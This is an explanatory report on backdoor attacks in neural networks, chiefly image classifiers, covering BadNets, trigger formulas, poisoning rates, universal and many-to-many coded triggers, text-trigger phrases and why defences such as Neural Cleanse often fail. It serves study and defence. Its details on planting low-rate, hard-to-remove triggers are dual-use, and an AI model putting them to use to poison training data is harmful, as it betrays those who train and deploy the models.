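# Backdoor triggers in neural networks: universal, class-specific and compositional

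## Backdoors, triggers and poisoned training data

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors into text, audio and image models and game-playing agents, but much of the field's vocabulary comes from image classification, where the mechanism is easiest to see.

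### From labelled images to a classifier

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes an image, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is its answer. A long stack of layers first turns the image into a vector, called the representation. A final layer then turns that vector into one score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write this as F(x) = Softmax(L(R(x))), where R(x) is the representation of the image x and L is the last layer. Two images with quite different representations can end up in the same class, and much work on detection depends on this.

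A training set pairs each image with a label, the class that a person or dataset has assigned to it. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct.

### The sticker on the stop sign

Anyone who can change the training data can therefore change the function. This is data poisoning, and the standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the usual starting point for the subject. (Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace a neural-network backdoor back to 2013, but they too date the surge of work to 2017.)

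Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images, superimposed a small picture, roughly the size of a Post-it note, on the sign in each copy, and changed the label on the altered stop signs from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained a standard network on the resulting dataset. In this attack, stop signs are the source class, speed limit signs are the target class, the superimposed picture is the trigger, and each relabelled copy is a poisoned sample.

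The backdoor works because the training set contains both clean stop signs with their correct label and stickered ones labeled as speed limits. The network can lower its loss on both groups only if its output depends on the sticker. Gu and colleagues picture the result as one network that classifies the sign, another that detects the sticker, and a last layer that outputs the attacker's label whenever the sticker is detected. The attacker cannot add parts to the user's architecture, so training has to fit both jobs into the same weights. In one of their traffic-sign models, they found groups of neurons late in the network that were active if and only if the sticker was present.

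They tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three models labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits. On signs without stickers, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. These averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. The bomb model's accuracy on speed-limit signs without stickers fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious. The group also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger can be a physical object as well as a digital edit.

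Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples and ordinary data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker perturbs after training to exploit a weakness the model already has. The perturbation depends on the model and usually on the individual input, whereas a backdoor attacker picks whatever trigger is convenient. Ordinary data poisoning aims to make a model worse overall, and the victim can see the damage in the test accuracy. The stop-sign attack is a "dirty-label" backdoor attack, meaning that it uses false labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters the image but leaves its label correct, so a person looking through the data sees nothing wrong.

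### The trigger as a formula

For stickers and similar marks there is a compact way to write down what the attacker does to an image. Tang and colleagues use a mask and a pattern:

A(x) = (1 − k) · x + k · d

Here x is the clean image, d is the pattern, and k is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where k is 1 and leaves it unchanged where k is 0.

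An image of four grey pixels can be written as x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. To stamp a white pixel and a black pixel over the last two positions, the attacker uses k = (0, 0, 1, 1) to mark the pixels to replace and d = (0, 0, 1, 0) to supply their new values. The first pixel stays at 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 = 0.2, and the third becomes 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 1 = 1. The full result is A(x) = (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0), and this trigger is a patch.

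If k is 0.2 everywhere and d is (1, 0, 1, 0), each new pixel is four fifths of the old one plus one fifth of the pattern, so A(x) = (0.36, 0.40, 0.92, 0.32). The image is still recognisable, with a faint pattern over all of it. This is a blended trigger. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) use this blending strength in some of their experiments in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) still uses this formula for the original white-square trigger, with different letters. The formula assumes that k and d are the same for every image. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, calls such triggers static, or sample-agnostic, and calls triggers that vary with each input dynamic. The formula also does not in general fit triggers that warp the image or shift its colours, because a pixel's new value then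 depends on its neighbours or on its own old colour.

### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of inputs meeting the full trigger condition that get the attacker's output. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, define it over a set D of test inputs x with true classes y:

ASR = (number of inputs in D for which F(A(x)) = φ(y)) ÷ (number of inputs in D)

Here F(A(x)) is the class the model predicts for the triggered image, and φ(y) is the class the attacker wants for an input whose true class is y. For a trigger meant only for stop signs, D should contain only stop signs. Papers differ on whether D includes inputs that already belong to the target class. Popovic and colleagues include them and call the difference small, which is reasonable when the rate is near 100%. The difference matters more when the rate is low. A perfectly accurate ten-class model with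 no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced test set because it classifies the target class correctly.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to match that of an honestly trained model, since it is the one thing a user is sure to check. A fair comparison should also test the honestly trained model on triggered inputs, because the trigger itself can cause errors, for example when a sticker covers part of a sign. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a yellow square cut the honestly trained model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

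The false activation rate is the share of inputs that meet only part of the trigger condition but still get the attacker's output. It matters for any trigger meant to work only under certain conditions. Tang and colleagues report such a figure, though not under that name, for a trigger meant to work on one class of traffic sign. The model classified 97% of triggered images from that class as the target, and misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. The 97% success rate alone would not distinguish this model from one in which the trigger works on every class.

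The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues thought it notable that their attack on handwritten digits succeeded with only 10% of the data poisoned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, needed 1 image in 3,000 for each patch trigger, though they were fine-tuning an already trained network. In a training set of over a million images, 1 in 3,000 is still several hundred images. Some of the altered samples may also be correctly labelled. The 2.1% that Tang and colleagues give for the model just described includes 0.1% of cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label.

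### Who controls what

Studies of backdoors differ widely in what they assume the attacker can do, and a result under one assumption may not hold under another.

The more limited attacker can alter only some of the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe a crowdsourcing worker or data curator who can change a fraction of the samples and their labels but does not take part in training or modify the finished model. The attacker in Schneider and colleagues edits part of a dataset collected from the web and has no access to the victim's model, but can use a public model for a similar task.

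An attacker who supplies the finished model is far more powerful. Gu and colleagues originally worried about this attacker in two situations. In the first, a user without the computing power to train a network sends the design and data to a cloud service, then accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on a private test set. In the second, the user downloads a ready-made model and retrains its last layers for a new task. To test the second case, Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American traffic-sign model on Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker, while a Swedish model derived from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. After retraining, the backdoor no longer produced a chosen label, but it still reduced accuracy on signs with the sticker.

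A supplier can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the weights directly. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* cites recent attacks that do this in under 100 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues list other points of entry, including tampered software libraries, devices that jointly train a model, and memory faults induced after the model is in use.

Defenders' access varies just as much. Tang and colleagues assume a defender who has the training data, the model and a small set of images known to be clean. Chen and colleagues do not require the clean set. Their defender can start with only the suspect data, train a network on it and examine how that network represents each sample. The defender in Popovic and colleagues has much less access, with only a few clean samples and a finished model that they can run but whose internals they cannot see. Reese,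 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019, also start from a buyer who receives a finished model, and they still class the complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved. The buyer's position is hard because, if the supplier edited the weights by hand, there are no poisoned samples to find.

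### The forms a trigger takes

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort image triggers into patches, blended patterns, semantic triggers (meaningful content such as an object) and transformations of the image. Casper and colleagues planted twelve backdoors of three types in a single network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, which makes their experiment useful for comparing some of these triggers. The network's accuracy on images without triggers fell by 2.9 percentage points.

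Four of the twelve used patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, pasted at a random place in the image. These succeeded on 92% to 98% of test images. Another four used style triggers, in which an algorithm repainted the whole image in the texture of jellybeans, wood grain, elephant skin or a jaguar's coat, with success rates from 82% to 100%. For the last four, the trigger was an ordinary object that already appeared in some photographs. The group found photographs containing a fork, for instance, and relabelled them "cicada" without editing the images. The success rates were much lower, between 30.8% and 42.8%, even though the group relabelled about twice as large a share of the images. A plausible reason is that forks differ from one another far more than copies of one smiley do.

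Some triggers change the whole image, so the many detectors that look for a small patch have no compact region to find. Reese and colleagues describe "instagram" triggers, which are global colour changes such as a sepia tone. Triggers can also be ordinary physical features, such as the glasses and arched eyebrows that Gao and colleagues show in face recognition.

In text, the usual trigger is a word or phrase. Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The classifier then marked positive reviews as negative whenever the signature appeared. Reese and colleagues encountered a trade-off in choosing a phrase while building test models. A string of random words is specific but conspicuous, while a common idiom attracts no notice but will eventually be typed by someone who sets off the backdoor by accident.

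### Three ways to classify a backdoor

A backdoor's behavior depends on three separate properties: which inputs it works on, which outputs it can produce, and how many features must be present to activate it. Little about these properties can be inferred from the form of the trigger.

| Question | Answer | Term | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs? | Inputs of every class | Universal trigger | Source-agnostic, class-agnostic, global |
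| | Only inputs of chosen source classes | Class-specific trigger | Source-specific, class-conditional, partial, class universal |
| Which outputs? | One target class | Single-target backdoor | All-to-one, many-to-one |
| | A class fixed by the input's true class | All-to-all backdoor | |
| | Any class, with a different trigger pattern for each | Many-to-many backdoor | Universal backdoor |
| How many features? | One | Single-feature trigger | |
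| | Several, all at once | Composite trigger, made of keys | |

The word "universal" appears twice in the table with different meanings, and this causes real confusion. Casper and colleagues call a trigger universal when it works on any source image, even though it leads to only one target class. Schneider and colleagues call a backdoor universal when it can send any input to any class the attacker likes, and *IU* (2026), which proposes a less visible attack of that kind, follows them. From here on "universal" has only the first meaning, and the second goes under the name many-to-many. (The rival terms are no safer. *SoK* at one point prints "source-agnostic" for both a trigger that works on one class and a trigger that works on all of them, evidently by a slip.)

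An all-to-all backdoor gives the attacker much less control over the output than a many-to-many one. In the version that Gu and colleagues built for handwritten digits, a single trigger makes the network classify each digit as the next one up. The trigger can produce every class, but an attacker with a picture of a 3 can only get a 4. With a many-to-many backdoor, the attacker can choose the output for each image by choosing the trigger pattern.

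Class-specific and composite triggers overlap somewhat. A class-specific trigger requires a combination of features, such as a sticker and a stop sign that must occur together. Casper and colleagues included class-specific triggers in their set because some network failures come from new combinations of features. The term "composite" is best kept for triggers whose features are separate from the class of the input, such as two different objects that must both appear.

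The stop-sign model has one target class and a trigger with one feature. Gu and colleagues report the sticker's success only on stop signs, so their figures fit two rules equally well. The network may have learned the class-specific rule that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed-limit sign, or the simpler, universal rule that anything with a sticker is a speed-limit sign.

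## Triggers that work on any input

Ordinary poisoned data pushes a network towards responding to a sticker on any image rather than only on stop signs. How strongly it does so depends mainly on how many classes the poisoned images came from.

### Why the trigger becomes a signal of its own

The poisoned stop signs differ in angle, lighting and background, but they all carry the same sticker and the same false label. No clean image has the sticker, so a network that responds to the sticker alone can give the attacker's label to every poisoned image without losing accuracy on the clean ones. A narrower rule that requires both the sticker and a stop sign does no better on this data and is probably harder to learn. Checking for the stop sign would improve accuracy if the training data also included yield signs with the sticker and their correct label, but the basic attack includes no such images.

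The training procedure also strengthens the trigger's influence. At each step it computes a gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that would alter the loss fastest, and combines the gradients of a batch of images. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the gradients of N poisoned images add up to roughly N times a single gradient that comes from the trigger. This happens because the trigger contributes in the same direction every time, while the contributions of backgrounds and lighting vary from image to image. This would explain earlier findings, cited in the paper, that networks fit poisoned samples faster than clean ones.

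Learning the trigger also interferes little with learning the normal task. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gradients of the two tasks were orthogonal, so a small step that improves the backdoor leaves the loss on clean images almost unchanged. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoored network as one that has learned two tasks with the same possible outputs and switches between them when the trigger appears.

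Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a very small case exactly. They assume two classes, with clean inputs of the source class scattered around a point μ and clean inputs of the target class around −μ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source-class samples, shifts each one by αv, and gives it the target label. Here v is the direction of the trigger and α is its strength. The model is a single artificial neuron, and the sign of its output decides the class:

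f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term measures how far the input extends in the direction u, and β sets its weight. If β is zero, the poisoned samples can only tilt the linear classifier. If u can adapt to the data, the direction that responds most to the poison is the trigger's direction, corrected for variation in the clean data. The squared term then works as a trigger detector beside the normal classifier. Seddik and Seddik fix u at this ideal direction to keep the algebra exact. When they instead trained all the parts together, u reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

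The detector lets an attacker use a much weaker trigger when the poisoning rate π is small. As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as 1/π^(1/2) without the detector, but only as 1/π^(1/4) with it. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many samples therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong without the detector and about 3.2 times as strong with it. In both cases the change in clean accuracy is of order π², so it is tiny when π is small. In experiments on three standard image datasets, a weaker trigger was also enough at every poisoning rate when networks were free to learn their own features. The theory doesn't answer the question about the stop signs, because it has only one class besides the target, which makes universal and class-specific triggers the same thing.

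Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat the trigger as simply one more feature of the data. In their definition a feature is a function φ that returns 1 if an image contains a certain thing, such as cat's ears or a red square, and 0 if it does not. They then let g(k) stand for a model's average output on images with that feature, measured for example by how well it predicts their labels, when exactly k of its training images had the feature and the tested image was not one of them. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

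s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The features of a rare dog breed are strong because a few pictures of the breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on it, whereas more pictures with sky or grass change very little. Khaddaj and colleagues base their detector on the assumption that a successful trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They did not show that this holds for every attack.

In one demonstration relevant to the choice between the two rules, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, even though they had altered only cat photographs.

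### The traffic-sign experiment

Tang and colleagues measured this carry-over on a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, with a small box as the trigger and class 0 as the target. From each source class they picked 200 images at random, pasted the box on them, changed their labels to 0 and added them to the training set. They did this with one to five source classes, and with ten. Since more classes also meant more poisoned images, they also tested 400, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 images from a single class. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results.

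They then put the box on test images from all 43 classes and counted how many the network classified as class 0. They also made trigger-only images by putting the box on random images that belonged to no class.

| Poisoned images (share of training set) | Source classes | All classes: sent to target | Source classes: sent to target | Trigger-only images: sent to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.5%) | 1 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
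| 400 (1.0%) | 1 | 56.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| 400 (1.0%) | 2 | 69.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 600 (1.5%) | 1 | 59.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 600 (1.5%) | 3 | 74.9% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 800 (2.0%) | 4 | 78.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 1,000 (2.5%) | 1 | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 (2.5%) | 5 | 83.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 (4.9%) | 1 | 67.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 (4.9%) | 10 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 100% |

Spreading poisoned images over more source classes does more to make a trigger universal than adding images. With 200 poisoned images from one class, the trigger worked on 54.6% of images across all classes. With 2,000 from that class, it worked on 67.1%, and with 2,000 spread over ten classes, it worked on 95.8%. Using 400 images from two classes was slightly more effective than using 2,000 from one.

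A small part of this rise is automatic, because the 43 tested classes include the ten source classes. If all the classes were the same size, a rate of 95.8% overall and 99.4% on the source classes would mean a rate of about 95% on the other 33, which the attacker had not tampered with.

Neither of the usual measurements would have revealed any of this. The success rate on the source classes stayed between 98.6% and 99.7%, and clean accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.7%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without poisoned data.

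The trigger-only images are the best evidence that the network learned the box as a separate signal, because they contained no sign for the box to combine with. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network probably uses the trigger as an alternative channel to the target class. This doesn't explain why, in the first row, the box sent 98.7% of random images to class 0 but only 54.6% of real signs.

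A plausible explanation is that the trigger and the sign each add to the score of a different class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box adds 8 points to the score for class 0. The network would then assign class 0 to a stop sign that scores 6 for "stop", but not to a yield sign that scores 10 for "yield". A random image scores low for every class, so 8 points is easily enough. Poisoning stop signs alone teaches the network to give the box enough points to exceed a stop sign's score. Poisoning ten classes teaches it to exceed the score of the most recognisable of the ten, which is enough for most other classes too. On this reading, the network trained on one source class has learned the broad rule, but its box adds too few points to work on every input. The percentages come from one dataset, one trigger and one target class,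 and would probably change with any of these.

### Clusters and trigger dominance

The network's representations show the same separation. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations of clean images from class 0 and triggered images from classes 3 and 5 along two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. In a network without a backdoor, the triggered images lay well away from class 0. In the backdoored network, the triggered images from the two classes partly overlapped, although they showed different signs. They still lay apart from the clean images of class 0, even though the network gave all of them the same label.

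A two-dimensional plot discards most of the dimensions, so groups that overlap on it may be separate in the full representation. The gap between the triggered images and the real class 0 is therefore stronger evidence than the mixing of classes 3 and 5.

This property, trigger dominance, means that the trigger largely determines an image's representation, whatever else the image shows. Dominance varies in degree, and Tang and colleagues measure it by the share of triggered images from all classes that the model classifies as the target. Many detectors depend on dominance because they look either for the separate cluster or for one pattern that sends any image to the same class.

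One such search method, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest pattern that does this. When Tang and colleagues ran it on five models with different degrees of dominance, the pattern it found shrank as dominance rose. Once the trigger worked on half of all images, the pattern was small enough to stand out from those for the other classes. The trigger planted through a single source class, at 54.6%, would be only just past that point. *AEVA* (2021) proves a related tendency for linear models: as the number of poisoned samples grows without limit, an adversarial pattern computed for the model ends up almost entirely on the trigger's pixels. Realistic attacks use a limited number of poisoned samples, so the proof explains the tendency but doesn't establish how strong it is at low poisoning rates. Cover samples can weaken dominance even when the attacker adds only a few.

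### Patterns computed for each image

The triggers described so far are fixed patterns, but a trigger can also work on any class while its pattern varies from image to image. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) classifies triggers separately as static or sample-specific and as source-specific or source-agnostic. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) use "universal" more loosely, for a fixed pattern as opposed to a "sample-specific" one. In this report, a sample-specific trigger is also universal if the attacker can compute a working pattern for an image of any class.

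Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, built such a trigger with a second network, a generator that takes an image and returns a pattern specific to it. They trained the generator and the classifier together on three kinds of input. Clean images kept their correct labels, and images with their own pattern got the target label. Images with a pattern made for another image also kept their correct labels and served as cover samples, which trained the classifier to ignore mismatched patterns.

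On three datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs), the matching pattern made the classifier assign between 99.3% and 99.8% of test images to the target class. With another image's pattern, the classifier still correctly classified 95.3% of the digits, 88.2% of the photographs and 96.8% of the signs. The test images and their patterns were new to the classifier, so it must have learned something about how a pattern fits its image rather than just memorizing a list of patterns.

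To get this result, Nguyen and Tran had to add a penalty to the loss that grows when the generator returns similar patterns for different images. Without it, the generator converges to one uniform pattern, as one would expect if a feature common to all poisoned images is the easiest to learn. The attack also assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that requires only altering the training data. It borrows a method from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. An encoder network writes a short string of text into each picture as faint noise that depends on the picture. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of test images in a 200-class set of photographs and on 100% in a set of faces. A fixed white square succeeded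 on 99.7% and 100%, so varying the pattern barely reduced the success rate.

Li and colleagues also tried adding to each image the noise generated for a different one. The success rate fell to 23.3% on the photographs but was still 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that the learned trigger carries over between faces because faces look so alike. Their definition of "sample-specific" requires only that no two images have the same trigger, whereas Nguyen and Tran also require that a trigger fail on the wrong image. The face model meets Li and colleagues' definition, even though it behaves almost as if the trigger were fixed.

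Li and colleagues also ran a version of the trigger-only test. They generated images of random pixels and used the encoder to embed its string in them. Both models assigned at least 99.9% of these images to the target class, so the content of the image was irrelevant, as it was with the box on the traffic signs. The representations were less clearly clustered, however, and a detector that scores images by how unusual their representations are gave unexpectedly high scores to clean images. A trigger can evidently control the output on any input without producing an easily identified cluster.

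### Colour filters

A filter that recolours the whole picture falls between a fixed pattern and a sample-specific one, because it applies the same rule to every image but changes the pixels by amounts that depend on the image. For example, a filter can turn a photograph grey by replacing the red, green and blue values of each pixel with their average. A reddish pixel (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which lowers its red value by 0.4 and raises the other two by 0.2. A bluish pixel (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) also becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but its blue value falls instead. A pixel that was already grey does not change.

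In Reese and colleagues' programme, some models had patch triggers that depended on colour, such as a polygon that worked only when it was red. Extending the colour condition from the patch to the whole image led to filter triggers, such as a sepia tone, which they call "instagram" triggers. They also call these triggers "global" because they cover the whole image, but elsewhere they use the same word for triggers that work on every class. A trigger can cover the whole image without working on every class. Casper and colleagues planted two of their style triggers, elephant skin and a jaguar's coat, to work on photographs of any class, and the other two, jellybeans and wood grain, to work on one source class each.

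A filter can act as a trigger in the same way as any other shared feature. If every poisoned image is sepia and no clean one is, the tint alone predicts the attacker's label. Unlike a made-up sticker, however, a sepia tint can also appear in ordinary old photographs, which may set off the backdoor by accident.

Filters are also a problem for NEO, a detector that paints over parts of an incoming image to see whether the model's answer changes. A sepia filter, for example, covers the whole image, so painting over one corner leaves the trigger in the rest. Liu and colleagues class NEO as ineffective against such image-wide triggers.

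## Backdoors that can send an input to any class

A many-to-many backdoor has a separate trigger pattern for each class. It suits an attacker who tampers with a public dataset before knowing who will train on it or which of its thousands of classes will matter.

### The cost of poisoning every class

The obvious method is to repeat a single-target attack once per class, with a new pattern each time. Such an attack usually alters hundreds of images, so Schneider and colleagues estimate that 1,000 of them would alter over 10% of ImageNet-1K, a standard set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

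Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, had already tried the obvious method, a separate patch for each class, on smaller datasets. When they poisoned 10% of the data, the attack succeeded 48.7% of the time on a dataset with ten classes and 0.3% of the time, no better than chance, on one with 200. Poisoning half the data raised the rates to 99.0% and 95.1%, but clean accuracy fell by more than five percentage points on both.

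Their own attack uses a generator, as Nguyen and Tran's did, but each faint pattern depends on the target class as well as the image. At a 10% poisoning rate, it succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on each of their four datasets. They assume the attacker controls training, but the patterns also worked on new networks trained from scratch on data poisoned with the finished generator. Schneider and colleagues say they were the first to study many-to-many backdoors, but they overlook this work. Their backdoors need a much lower poisoning rate and cover many more classes.

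### A code for each class

Schneider and colleagues design the patterns so that similar classes get similar patterns. They run sample images of every class through a public classifier and compress the representations to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes. They average these numbers for each class, then turn each average into a bit, which is 1 if the average is above the mean across all classes and 0 otherwise. The patch version of the trigger shows the resulting 30-bit code as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image. The blended version shows it as coloured rectangles laid faintly over the whole image.

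A toy version has four classes and three features, which might be fur, yellowish colour and wheels. (The features that a network learns are rarely this easy to name.) Suppose the average fur value is 0.9 for ginger cats, 0.8 for wolves, 0.1 for school buses and 0.2 for fire engines. The mean of these averages is 0.5, so the two animals get a 1 as their first bit and the two vehicles get a 0. The other features work the same way.

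| Class | Fur | Yellowish colour | Wheels | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| School bus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |

Suppose the attacker relabels many images as cats, buses and fire engines, each with the matching code, but only one image as a wolf. The wolf code shares its first and last bits with the cat code and its middle bit with the fire-engine code. The network can therefore learn from the other classes that a 1 in the first square goes with furry things. It has already learned from clean photographs that something with fur, no yellow and no wheels is probably a wolf, so it needs very little extra poison to associate 100 with "wolf". If the patterns were random, the wolf pattern would share nothing useful with the others, and the network could learn it only from images relabelled "wolf".

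Schneider and colleagues call this effect inter-class poison transferability. Let ASR(y) be the share of test images that the network assigns to class y when they carry the trigger for y. If A and B are two sets of target classes with no class in common, poison transfers between them when

average of ASR(a) over A ↑ ⟹ average of ASR(b) over B ↑

Making the attack work better on the classes in A also makes it work better on the classes in B. The backdoor's overall success rate is the average of ASR(y) over all classes.

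### Results on 1,000 classes

As a baseline, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a grid of randomly coloured squares of the same size and in the same place. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet-1K with each kind of poison.

| Poisoned images (share of training set) | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
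| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 classes, a network that ignores the trigger would score 0.1%, so most of the baseline figures mean that the attack failed completely. The coded patch reached 80.1% with only two poisoned images per class. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoors, since every backdoored network scored at least 68.49%, the accuracy of a network trained on clean data.

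The last row undermines the paper's opening estimate, because random patches with no shared structure worked perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, far below 10%. For patches, the code therefore reduces the poison needed by a factor of about four, though its success rate at the lower poisoning rate was 80% rather than perfect. The saving may be larger for blended patterns, because the random ones never worked.

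The coded patch's success rate levels off just below 96%, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to the length of the code. Thirty bits allow over a billion codes, but the codes follow the features of the classes, so two very similar classes can end up with the same code or nearly the same one. If two classes share a code, the network gives the same answer for both, and their average success rate cannot exceed 50%. The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With 5,000 poisoned images, the success rate was 100% for the median class and 0% for the worst, so a minority of classes accounts for the shortfall. A longer code would separate more classes, but the network would need more poisoned images to learn it.

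The baseline jumps from 2.1% to 100% for a different reason. The random patches share nothing, so the network had to memorise each one from a handful of examples, and it did this for either nearly all the classes or almost none. It learned them only after about 70 passes through the training data, when it had begun to overfit (memorise individual training images). Stopping training early, as many users do to avoid overfitting, would usually prevent this backdoor. The network learned the coded patches gradually from the start, so stopping early enough to avoid them would also reduce clean accuracy.

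This all-or-nothing behaviour may also explain why Doan and colleagues' separate patches failed with 200 classes at a 10% poisoning rate, while random patches succeeded here with 1,000 classes and far less poison. Small differences in the training schedule could determine whether the network memorises the patterns.

### Up to 6,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues then moved to larger sets of photographs and kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000.

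| Classes | Training images | Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Coded patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,024,392 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5,513,146 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7,804,447 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The paper's abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning only 0.15% of the data. With 6,000 classes, the attack succeeds 47.31% of the time. This is thousands of times better than chance, but the attack would still fail slightly more than half the time for a randomly chosen image and target class. "Controlling" is a fair description of the result on 4,000 classes, but it somewhat overstates the result on 6,000.

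The experiment cannot show whether the extra classes caused the decline, because the number of poisoned images per class fell at the same time. ImageNet-1K also had two poisoned images per class at its lowest poisoning rate, and the success rate was 80.1%. This suggests that the extra classes do make the attack harder, but the larger experiments also used a deeper network, a shorter training run and a different public model to compute the codes.

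A 30-bit code reached 99.73% on 2,000 classes, where collisions should be more common than on 1,000, so code length alone cannot explain the ceiling near 96%. How well the public model separates the classes probably matters too.

### One poisoned image per class

The most direct evidence for transfer comes from an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They poisoned exactly one image per class in 100 of the classes, then added more and more poison to the other 900 and measured the attack only on the 100. The success rate rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although the poison aimed at those 100 classes had not changed. It did not rise with random patterns.

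The extra poison did not need to cover most of the dataset. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate on the 100 classes was 72.8% when the rest of the poison was spread over 900 other classes and 67.7% when it was concentrated in only 100 others. Checking only the images labelled with a sensitive class is therefore not enough to rule out an attack on that class. A careful check might find the single poisoned image there, but if it misses that image, poison in other classes can still make the attack succeed. Every class tested had one poisoned image, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would work on a class with none.

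### How well defences cope

Schneider and colleagues tested four ways of removing a backdoor, which were further training on clean images, deleting parts of the network that clean images do not activate, Neural Cleanse, and aligning the network's internal activity with that of a retrained copy. They allowed about 12,800 clean images, 1% of the dataset, and stopped any method that lowered accuracy on clean images by more than two points. Neural Cleanse had the largest effect, lowering the success rate of the backdoor planted with 2,000 images from 80.1% to 70.1%. With 5,000 or 8,000 poisoned images, no method lowered the success rate by more than one point. Further training removed the 2,000-image backdoor entirely when the defender had 512,466 clean images, about 40% of the dataset, which is more than most users could check by hand.

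The random patches were just as hard to remove, and still worked at least 98% of the time after every defence, so the shared code does not explain the backdoor's resistance. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work that found backdoors in ImageNet-1K networks generally hard to remove.

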